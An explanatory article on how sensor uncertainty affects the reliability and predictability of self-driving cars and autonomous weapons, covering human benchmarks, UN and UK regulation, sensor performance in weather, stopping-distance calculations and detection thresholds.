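# Sensor uncertainty and predictability in autonomous systems: how to judge whether a machine will behave as reliably as a human operator

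## What sensor uncertainty, reliability and predictability mean

Sensor uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the state of the world after a machine's sensors have measured it. A camera facing a low sun or a radar picking up an echo from a bridge supplies incomplete or partly wrong data, and the machine still has to act on it. Engineers have dealt with this problem for as long as they have built controlled machines. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have made it a public concern because they act on the data without a person checking it first, and their errors can kill bystanders.

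People who judge an autonomous machine usually have to decide whether it may do a task that a person does now. A regulator decides this for a driverless taxi, a fleet operator for the next hundred cars, and a commander for a weapon. The vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

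"Match or exceed" involves at least two comparisons, because a machine can get the task right as often as a person and still be far harder to predict.

### From sensing to acting

Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the traditional controlled machine as a loop. Sensors measure physical quantities, software tracks how those quantities change and computes a response, and actuators (motors, brakes, fins) turn the response into movement. Cruise control in a car works this way.

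A machine that works without an operator needs a longer chain of steps. Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a street lined with vans. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) sense the scene. Software detects a patch in the data that stands out from the road and classifies it as a cyclist. It tracks the patch from frame to frame to estimate the cyclist's position, speed and heading, then forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds, including, say, a one-in-ten chance that she swings out around a van. It then chooses a manoeuvre, and the steering and brakes carry it out. An autonomous weapon follows the same steps, but the final choice is whether to attack.

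Every link in the chain adds uncertainty. Sensors add noise to what they measure, and Pinto points out that they may also stop working or go on producing wrong measurements, which engineers need different mechanisms to catch. Actuators are imprecise too. The big difference from cruise control is in the middle of the chain, where the software has to interpret the measurements. Cruise control regulates speed, which its sensor already provides, but no known equation leads from pixel values to "cyclist", so engineers approximate the relationship with a model that they fit to data. Forecasting adds more uncertainty because a plan reaches much further ahead than a control loop does. Errors in one link also affect the links after it. If the software classifies the cyclist as a post, it will forecast that she stays put, and a collision can follow even if every later link works perfectly.

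Sensor uncertainty includes doubt about what the data mean, as well as electrical noise. A perfectly sharp image, for example, may not show whether a person at the kerb is about to cross. Sensor uncertainty is also only part of the uncertainty in a whole system. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems in Germany, lists five places where uncertainty can arise: the environment, the choice of model, the system's own functions, its goals and its resources (for instance, a processor that drops out at random).

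### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. Engineers usually express a component's reliability through its time to failure. If a part fails at time T, the probability that it has failed by time t is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the average of T is the mean time to failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure during a period of length t is e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ.

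Acceptable failure rates differ enormously between fields. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, puts the standard for an aircraft at about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. He puts it at around 10⁻⁶ for a rocket and up to 10⁻⁴ for "best-effort" systems, which are not built to safety-critical standards.

A hypothetical car that fails once in a million miles, at an average of 30 miles an hour, would fail about once every 33,000 hours, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. A single owner would probably never experience a failure, but an operator running 1,000 such cars for ten hours a day would see one about every three days. Whether the car counts as reliable depends on how serious the failures are, since a needless stop does less harm than a crash, and on how well human drivers perform on the same streets. A claim that the car is reliable therefore needs to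 state the failure rate and the conditions.

The mathematics of time to failure also works well for a lidar unit that burns out, but not for a classifier that mistakes a cyclist for a post, since nothing has broken. The error will probably recur whenever a similar scene does, so its rate depends on how often such scenes occur where the car drives. The rate can therefore change as soon as the car moves to another city, even with the same hardware and code.

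Predictability is how well a specified person, with specified information, can anticipate what the system will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the idea that AI should do what we expect it to do. But an engineer who has the logs, a passenger, and a pedestrian who has half a second and a view of the bonnet expect different things. So unlike a reliability figure, a claim about predictability has to name the observer.

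Predictability and reliability can differ widely, as two hypothetical cars show. The first always stops in fog. Anyone who knows this can predict its behaviour exactly, but the car can't get anyone to work on a foggy morning. The second is the million-mile car described above, supposing that nobody, including its makers, knows what triggers its failures. It completes nearly every trip, but nobody can predict the rare occasions when it will fail.

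The owner of the first can check the weather forecast and send a human driver. The owner of the second can plan for the number of failures, but doesn't know which streets to avoid or when to post a supervisor. UNIDIR, in its summary of *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report on data problems in military systems, describes such failures as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A foreseeable failure rate may be enough for a fleet, since an insurer can price it, but it is much less useful to a commander who has to take precautions for a particular village on a particular night.

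### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) comes from randomness or noise, and more knowledge of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data, more tests or better models could reduce it.

A self-driving car faces both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each lidar reading is the true distance plus some noise, z = x + ε. This uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of study will make the next reading exact. If the same car enters a region whose road markings differ from those in its training data, the uncertainty about where the lane runs is epistemic, and engineers can reduce it by collecting images of those markings.

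In an invented example, an armed drone circles over an area until its software finds a target. Heat shimmer above the ground makes a truck's outline waver differently in each infrared frame, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. The truck is an ambulance whose crew has welded on a cage to protect it from drones, and the training images included no vehicle of that shape. This creates epistemic uncertainty, which a steadier image would not reduce.

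A designer can compensate for noise by leaving a wider margin, slowing the machine down or adding a sensor. Safety-critical systems often use two or three sensors to measure the same quantity and a voting scheme to select which measurement to use, but voting protects only against faults that the sensors do not share. Three cameras whose classifiers learned from the same images would all misjudge the caged ambulance. Pinto gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the care needed to avoid shared faults. Its flight controls run on different processors, with different programming languages and compilers, so that a single flaw does not make every channel fail.

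It also matters whether a person or some part of the system detects the gap in knowledge. Fraunhofer's scale of uncertainty runs from a recognized lack of knowledge, through an unrecognized one, to one that cannot be recognized. A machine can slow down or hand over control if it detects the gap. Otherwise it continues as if nothing were missing and is no longer well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

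Researchers dispute how cleanly aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate, and the line is most obviously blurred for human behaviour. Fraunhofer classes the uncertainty that people cause as aleatoric. Pinto, writing about algorithms that try to learn what users want, attributes people's unpredictability to lack of knowledge. Both positions are defensible because the answer depends on what the system measures. If software receives only positions and speeds, it cannot distinguish two pedestrians on identical paths, so it can only treat it as chance when one of them steps into the road. A camera that detects which way they are looking can explain some of that difference, which means that part of the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. The effect of lidar noise can also be reduced. Averaging n independent readings of a parked car shrinks the spread of the estimate by a factor of √n,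 but this does not work for a car crossing the junction at speed, because it moves between readings.

An engineer who calls an uncertainty aleatoric is in effect saying that more data are not worth collecting. That judgment depends on which sensors and model the engineer has assumed, so it is sensible to ask what they are.

### The conditions of use and the levels of driving automation

For driving, the "stated conditions" under which reliability holds are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* credits the definition to J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International defines the terms used in driving automation. The new UN regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its ODD,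 according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt.

The fog car's stops count as failures to complete the task if its maker includes fog in the ODD, but as correct behaviour if the maker excludes it. Excluding fog therefore improves the reliability figure without any change to the car's software. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know the ODD and how much of a human driver's ordinary year falls inside it.

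J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the boundary that matters here is between 2 and 3. Levels 0 to 2 are driver support, according to The Robot Report's account of the 2021 revision. A Level 2 car may handle speed and steering together, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such person but works only in limited areas or circumstances, and Level 5 has no such limits. Choosing the destination and route is not part of the driving task at any level.

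The safety record of a Level 2 car reflects how the machine and its human driver performed together, whether the driver was watchful or inattentive, so we cannot tell from it what the machine would have done alone.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Limited predictability is therefore almost part of the definition. The definition excludes a remotely piloted drone whose operator decides on each strike, but it includes a weapon that attacks whatever matches a fixed sensor profile, even if the weapon uses no artificial intelligence.

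States have spent more than a decade negotiating how to characterise autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft from their group of experts, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a human set the target parameters beforehand. In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, its chair stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished between attackers choosing a particular formation as the target and attackers giving the system a class of objects, such as tanks, and leaving it to find them. A system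 that chooses within a class still falls under the characterisation.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) objects that the final report no longer refers to predictability and reliability. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. In November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

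The closest equivalent to an ODD for weapons, though not under that name, is a list in the 2025 draft of what states should restrict: the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks that a system may carry out on its own. One difference is that an enemy has good reason to push a weapon into conditions it wasn't designed for, whereas a car encounters fog by accident. Pinto lists this as one way to attack such a system.

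### The order of the judgement

The first step in judging a machine is to choose the human whose performance it has to match. The next is to examine the limits of its sensors, how those limits affect its behaviour, and whether it can detect when its sensors are missing something. The judge then measures response time, tests whether people can predict what the machine will do, and reviews its record in actual use. The last step is to establish who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Most of the measured evidence comes from cars, because realistic tests and public records of autonomous weapons are scarce.

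## Choosing which human to compare the machine with

"As reliable as a human" has no definite meaning unless we specify which human. A car may outperform a drunk driver but fall well short of a driving examiner. People who assess automated cars mostly use one of four human benchmarks: the average driver, the attentive and unimpaired driver, the "careful and competent" driver of vehicle regulation, and the reasonable driver of negligence law. A car can pass one and fail another, so the choice of benchmark can determine the result before testing begins.

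### The average driver

Analysts calculate the average driver's crash rate by dividing all drivers' crashes, including those of drunk and drowsy drivers, by the total distance or time driven. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes several safety targets based on such rates. The international standard ISO 21448 uses accidents per kilometre, while an EU regulation of 2022 uses accidents per hour so that a vehicle's speed does not distort the figure. A related target, positive risk balance, requires only that automated cars do less harm overall than human driving does.

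Whether a machine makes the roads safer can depend on whose driving it replaces. In an invented example, attentive drivers have 5 crashes per million miles, impaired drivers have 45, and impaired drivers account for 5% of the miles. The average is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 45 = 7 crashes per million miles. A machine with 6 is better than the average driver but worse than an attentive one. It would reduce crashes by a seventh if it replaced all human driving, but if it replaced only the trips of attentive drivers, crashes on those trips would rise by a fifth.

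The average also varies with place, period and type of vehicle. The European Transport Safety Council warned EU regulators against using decades-old national data for services such as automated valet parking. It wants recent figures for the particular area and service, and a target stricter than those figures, because the EU plans to make its roads safer.

Even with good statistics on human drivers, showing that a car does better takes a very long time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate, based on fatal accidents in Germany, that a car would have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that it is about twice as good as human-driven vehicles. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would need about 60 years. Leaving careless and incompetent drivers out of the benchmark would lengthen the test further, since better drivers have fewer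 fatal crashes. This is a large part of why engineers use a modelled driver, which they can put through the same simulated emergencies as the car.

### The attentive, unimpaired driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its software with a modelled human driver who is sober and always watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The company's engineers collect dangerous situations from human crashes and near-crashes, from their own test driving and from expert knowledge of the area. They run the software through these situations, mostly in simulation, and compare the resulting collisions and serious injuries with those of the modelled driver.

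NIEON is a demanding benchmark. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real driver can match it, because everybody looks away from the road at times, if only to adjust the controls. The engineers also calculate what would happen if the model braked, swerved left or swerved right, and count only the best result, which gives it an advantage over a real driver, who has to pick one. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, where the model replaced a driver responding to somebody else's surprising move, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

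However, the test covers only emergencies that another road user starts. It leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo evaluates by other methods. A car could beat NIEON at avoiding vehicles that run red lights and still crash more often than the average driver because it pulls out in front of people or because its cameras fail in heavy rain. A claim that a car "outperforms an attentive human" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the situations.

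Waymo sorts scenarios into groups by the kind of conflict and the other party involved, and requires its software to perform comparably to the model or better within each group. Good results with other cars therefore can't offset poor results with cyclists. Waymo doesn't require the software to beat the model in every variation of every scenario, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. The grouping is a sensible compromise, although its value depends on which scenarios Waymo's own engineers put into the library.

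### The careful and competent driver in regulation

Regulators have mostly settled on a "careful and competent" driver ("competent and careful" in the UN texts). In Britain the phrase is older than automated cars. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a UK government research publication, describes it as the legal benchmark for human drivers. A motorist whose driving falls below that standard commits the offence of careless driving, and one whose driving falls far below it may be guilty of dangerous driving.

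Wang and colleagues treat "careful" and "competent" as separate requirements. A careful driver recognises a risk in time, though one who is too careful would hold up traffic. A competent driver handles an emergency well once it arrives, a skill that ordinary driving hardly tests. They therefore recommend building the model from the performance of skilled, experienced drivers in critical situations.

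UN Regulation 157 governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems at speeds of up to 130 km/h. Some of its requirements are numerical. According to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the system's duty to avoid a vehicle that cuts in applies only if, among other conditions, the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations without a specific rule, the system must minimize risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

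The regulation's guidance includes two models of the "competent and careful" driver. In one, the driver has a fixed reaction time, while in the other, the driver can anticipate trouble and slow down gently beforehand. A driver who anticipates can avoid more collisions, so the same crash may count as unavoidable under the first model and avoidable under the second.

**The UN's newer rules on automated driving.** The June 2026 vote covered two parallel texts, which GlobalAutoRegs, a registry of vehicle rules, lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They belong to different treaties and have different legal effects. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but Regulation 185 was still formally a draft on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it. It counts as adopted six months after that notification,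 around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

The global technical regulation takes effect in each country only through that country's own procedures. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the draft into its regulations, though the draft may still influence American rules.

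Both texts call for evidence and sound safety management from manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) includes an explanation by a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft, but one of its general requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", a stricter standard than any human benchmark.

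In Regulation 185, the duty to match a competent and careful driver is only "a general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for applying it, under which manufacturers would explain how they defined this driver and how their definition fits national conditions. They could use a modelled driver, a list of good driving behaviours or a combination, and no method would count as better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the standard after comparing their cars with different humans, and an approval authority would have to examine the choice in each safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance goes to the UN forum in November 2026 for possible adoption in March 2027.

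**The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024.** The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough for public roads. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads of Great Britain safer than they would be without them. The second aim concerns total harm on the roads, so a machine can meet it and still miss the first. In the invented example above, a machine with 6 crashes per million miles would do this if it replaced every driver.

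In *Automated vehicles*, the UK Department for Transport (2026) published a draft statement of ten safety principles on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the minimum safety standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The Department argues that this already exceeds the average, which includes people who can drive well but are distracted or drunk.

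Opinion on the standard is divided. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. Their respondents agreed only that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that machines could meet even this one.

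The Department also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, records from some police forces are unreliable, and crash figures would arrive only after the decision to authorise a car. The draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can test. A car should follow the Highway Code, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, stay within its design limits and behave in a way that other road users understand. Any comparison with people must use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

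The Department expects cars that behave this way to be as safe as careful and competent drivers collectively, and expects the roads to become safer as a result. The inference is reasonable for a human candidate, because someone who can handle a roundabout in the rain can almost certainly recognise a lorry lying on its side. A machine may have one ability without the other. It might drive flawlessly for an examiner and still have a gap in its training that the test route doesn't expose. The government's yearly review of the fleet's performance could reveal such a gap, but only after the cars are on the road.

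A list of behaviours also doesn't define how good the driver has to be. In the Department's public workshops, participants often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving exam. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which a car that matches an ordinary competent motorist might not meet.

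### The reasonable driver and the duty of care

Courts use a fourth benchmark, the reasonable driver, when somebody has been hurt. Under the law of negligence, a driver owes other road users a duty of care and is liable for harm that a reasonable driver would have avoided. The standard makes little allowance for personal weaknesses. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one. A motorist who runs over somebody on a crossing because he wasn't looking is also liable, even if he can prove he has driven safely for thirty years.

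The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen want to hold automated cars to the same rule. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they propose comparing the car's conduct in each crash with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done. As Wang and colleagues put it, the car is to blame if it causes an accident that a careful and competent driver would not have caused in the same situation. If such a driver could not have avoided the harm either, nobody is liable for the way the car drove.

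Koopman and Widen give three reasons not to judge safety by averages alone. A fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting risk onto a vulnerable group, such as pedestrians, and the average would hide the shift. Averages are also of little use at deployment, because no one yet has enough driving data to calculate them reliably, whereas a court can examine one crash without waiting for a billion kilometres of data. Finally, liability for each negligent act gives the developer a reason to keep correcting the software even after the fleet's overall figures look good.

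The reply is that a case-by-case standard, unlike an average, leaves out the lives saved. A court never hears about the crash a drunk man would have caused if he had driven himself home instead of taking a driverless taxi. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, introducing cars only slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives over the long run than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The UK Department for Transport similarly warns that a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver would delay the safety benefits.

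The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can use averages to decide whether to admit a fleet, while a court can use the duty of care to decide who pays for a particular injury. A company whose cars rarely crash would also rarely face a claim, so case-by-case liability need not keep a life-saving fleet off the road. It could if courts awarded much higher damages against companies than against private motorists, which supporters of early deployment have reason to worry about. But saving lives elsewhere does not justify making the injured person bear the cost of a mistake that an ordinary driver would not have made.

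Negligence law also has gaps, because it normally becomes relevant only after someone has suffered harm. A car that runs red lights at empty junctions every night would immediately fail the British draft principles, but it could go years without a successful negligence claim.

### Soldiers as the benchmark for weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known comparison between autonomous weapons and people in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He starts from how soldiers actually behave. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, and angry ones take revenge. He cites, among other evidence, a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which those with high levels of anger were more likely to report mistreating civilians. Exhausted people under stress also tend to notice whatever confirms their expectations.

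Arkin argues that a robot would not share these weaknesses. It has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is more certain of its target, even at the risk of its own destruction. It could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. He proposes a software "ethical governor" that would block any attack outside the laws of war. He expects such machines to still make mistakes, but argues that future ones might make fewer than soldiers do, at least in narrow missions.

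Arkin's human benchmark resembles the average driver, since it includes people at their worst. His case would be considerably weaker if he compared the machine with the operator of a remotely piloted drone, who sits far from the fighting and has no reason to fear for her life. She can still be tired or wrong, but the machine gains no advantage over her from being expendable.

Human Rights Watch raises a deeper objection in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It imagines a mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game because he knows how parents and children behave, while an autonomous weapon might detect one person running towards it and two others who are armed. Being calm would not give a machine the soldier's knowledge. Arkin's robot can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by waiting for another sensor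 reading, but waiting does not reduce the epistemic uncertainty of software that has never encountered such a scene.

Critics of the comparison conclude that an average of soldiers' errors is the wrong measure. The laws of war require attackers to judge each attack on its circumstances, including whether the people targeted are fighters and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so correctly holding fire in one village does not make up for an unlawful attack in the next. This is essentially Koopman and Widen's argument about the duty of care, and it is open to the same reply, because soldiers misread situations too and fewer civilian deaths would matter whatever the law says about individual attacks. The dispute would be easier to settle if anyone could compare how often machines misunderstand a scene with how often soldiers lose control.

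### When the machine fails at something easy

All four benchmarks become harder to apply when a machine makes mistakes that people rarely make. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. Few people could have reacted faster to the original collision, but almost any driver who knew he had just hit someone would have stayed where he was.

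Suppose human drivers in a city kill 20 people a year, and a driverless fleet that replaces them kills 10, eight of them in situations that an alert person would have handled easily. The fleet is clearly safer than the average driver, but under Koopman and Widen's standard its maker is liable for eight deaths. Both findings are correct, and a regulator who banned the fleet because of the second would be accepting ten more deaths a year.

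Even so, there are good reasons to ask for more than a lower average crash rate. A failure in an easy case suggests that the developer's tests missed something, so the fleet's past crash rate may be a poor guide to its future one. All the cars run the same software, so a scene that causes one to fail could cause all of them to fail, whereas one motorist's lapse does not cause others to make the same mistake. People also rely on ordinary competence when they decide how to behave near a car. A pedestrian in a bright coat steps onto a crossing because she expects any driver to see her, and she cannot tell that this one won't.

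Matching the average driver is therefore best treated as a minimum. A judge should also ask for results broken down by type of road user and situation, as in Waymo's tests, and treat every failure that an attentive person would have avoided as a defect to explain, however good the overall result. For autonomous weapons, nobody has a reliable average for human performance, so the easy cases are also the most practical place to start. A weapon that mistakes a parent chasing her children for an attacker has failed, regardless of the condition of the soldier it would replace.

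## Tracing how the limits of sensors change what the machine does

After choosing a human benchmark, an evaluator needs to find out how far the machine can sense and what it does when its readings are uncertain. Sensor range limits speed. A car that detects a pedestrian at 40 metres has to drive more slowly than one that detects her at 100 metres, but the second car loses much of its advantage if it then takes two seconds to identify her as a pedestrian.

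### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. Software can use the image to read a sign or tell a pedestrian from a post, but a single image contains no distances, so the software has to infer them. Lidar measures distance directly by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A pulse that returns after a millionth of a second has hit something 150 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves and can also measure how fast an object is approaching, because motion shifts the frequency of the echo.

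*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from an outdoor testbed in England. The National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, pointed several sensors of each type at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. The sensors ran day and night, whatever the weather, from January 2022 to March 2024. The table describes the three sensors whose results the paper presents.

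| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures directly | Brightness and colour | Distance | Distance and closing speed |
| Field of view | 20° wide | 360° | 18° (long-range beam), 120° (short-range beam) |
| Nominal range | Depends on the light and the size of the object | 220 m | 250 m and 70 m |
| Detail | One pixel covers about 1.2 cm at 100 m | A cloud of points that thins out with distance | One point or a few per target |

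A sensor's nominal range is longer than its useful range. The lidar's nominal range of 220 metres is the distance at which it still gets at least three points back from a dark target that reflects 10% of the light. With three points, the software can detect that something is there but can determine very little about what it is. Even at 100 metres, a typical 64-beam lidar that scans 20 times a second would get only two or three points back from a standing adult.

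The camera captures far finer detail only because its lens covers a narrow strip of the scene. If a camera had a 100° view and 1,280 pixels across, each pixel would cover about 19 cm at 100 metres, so a pedestrian would be less than three pixels wide. Developers therefore use many cameras with different lenses. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about 3 cm apart at 100 metres, but only at the centre of their gaze.

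### How darkness and weather degrade them

Darkness barely affects lidar and radar because they supply their own light or radio waves, but cameras and eyes depend on headlights and streetlights at night. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of research on drivers' eyes, describes experiments in which people drove past roadside objects without knowing that anything was there. They noticed the objects later at night than by day, and high beams helped only slightly. The distance at which they noticed the objects also varied greatly between drivers, so human eyesight at night is not a single benchmark. Clothing also makes a large difference to how well a person stands out. In the driving simulator in *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, a man in grey had a contrast of 81% against the background, while a man in black had 29%.

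Cameras and lidar, like human drivers, have trouble detecting an object when a low sun appears close to it.

Light that travels a distance R through fog keeps a fraction e^(−αR) of its strength, where α measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light is left, which gives V = ln 20/α, or about 3/α. Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to a camera, and the fog adds a glow that reduces the contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction left is e^(−2αR). If visibility is 50 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast in the camera image, while the lidar receives only 0.25% of the echo it would get in clear air. Lidar can detect very faint echoes, so its disadvantage is smaller than the twentyfold difference between these figures, but droplets close to the car also send back echoes that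 can look like an object.

Car radar passes through fog almost undisturbed because fog droplets, at 0.001 to 0.04 mm, are much smaller than its wavelength, which is about 4 mm at 77 GHz (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026, *FogDrive*). Raindrops can be several millimetres across, much closer to the wavelength, and heavy rain weakens the signal. In the heaviest downpour at the English testbed, more than 100 mm an hour with some hail, the echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength, and the target almost disappeared. The echo took some time to recover after the rain eased.

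Published figures for lidar vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites outdoor measurements in which fog and snow shortened the detection distance by 25%, although nobody had accurately recorded how dense the fog was. It also cites a simulation in which rain of 45 mm an hour shortened the distance by about 30% and removed 45% of the points. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2026 review, reports that lidar visibility can fall from 2 km to 1.2 km in rain of only 2 mm an hour. That drop is less severe than it sounds, because 2 km is far beyond the range of a car's lidar. If "visibility" has its usual meaning, the formula above implies that the echo from a target at 200 metres would weaken by about a third.

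At the testbed, it rained for 1,062 hours in a little over two years, about one hour in 20, and visibility was below a kilometre for 206 hours, about one in 100. Smith and colleagues had hoped to find the rain rate or visibility at which a sensor can no longer be trusted, but they concluded that such a limit is hard to set because rain varies even within 250 metres and water on the sensor's window or on the target also changes the reading. An operational design domain (ODD) that excludes rain above a certain rate is therefore only a rough guide to when the sensors will work.

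Dirt, frost and dust can also build up on the sensor. They block the same part of the view in every frame, so taking more readings doesn't help, and designers rely on wipers, heaters and water-repellent coatings. A parked van hides a child from nearly any sensor on the car, just as it hides her from a driver. Increasing the sensors' range doesn't solve this, so the car has to slow down in advance in case someone steps out.

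### From range to speed

To stop before it reaches an obstacle, a car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop within a distance d:

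v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

In a hypothetical example, a car has 60 metres of usable sight, brakes at 6 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds to respond. Its highest safe speed is √(9 + 720) − 3 = 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. If the system waits another 0.5 seconds to confirm what it sees, that speed falls to about 21.5 m/s, or 77 km/h. Without the extra wait, a wet road that cuts braking to 4 m/s² lowers the highest safe speed to 20 m/s.

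Misjudging these small differences can cause a collision. At 24 m/s, a car that could otherwise stop safely travels 24 metres before it brakes if it needs the extra half second. That leaves 36 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s (43 km/h), half its original speed.

Usable sight has to mean the distance at which the car reliably detects the hardest-to-see obstacle it must avoid, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. The calculation also assumes the obstacle is stationary. An oncoming car covers part of the distance itself, so the safe speed is lower.

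### From a doubtful reading to a braking decision

Detection software scores how much each part of the scene resembles an object, such as a pedestrian, and reports the object if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that detection scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for empty road and 3 for a pedestrian. With the threshold at 1.5, the detector misses 7% of pedestrians and reports one in 7% of the empty places it checks. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6% of empty places but increases missed pedestrians to 31%. If fog weakens the signal and lowers the average pedestrian score to 2, the detector misses 31% of pedestrians even with the threshold at 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings misses back down to 7% but causes false alarms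 in 31% of empty places. In practice, fog may also raise the scores of empty places, since its echoes can cause false detections, according to *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*, a 2020 review.

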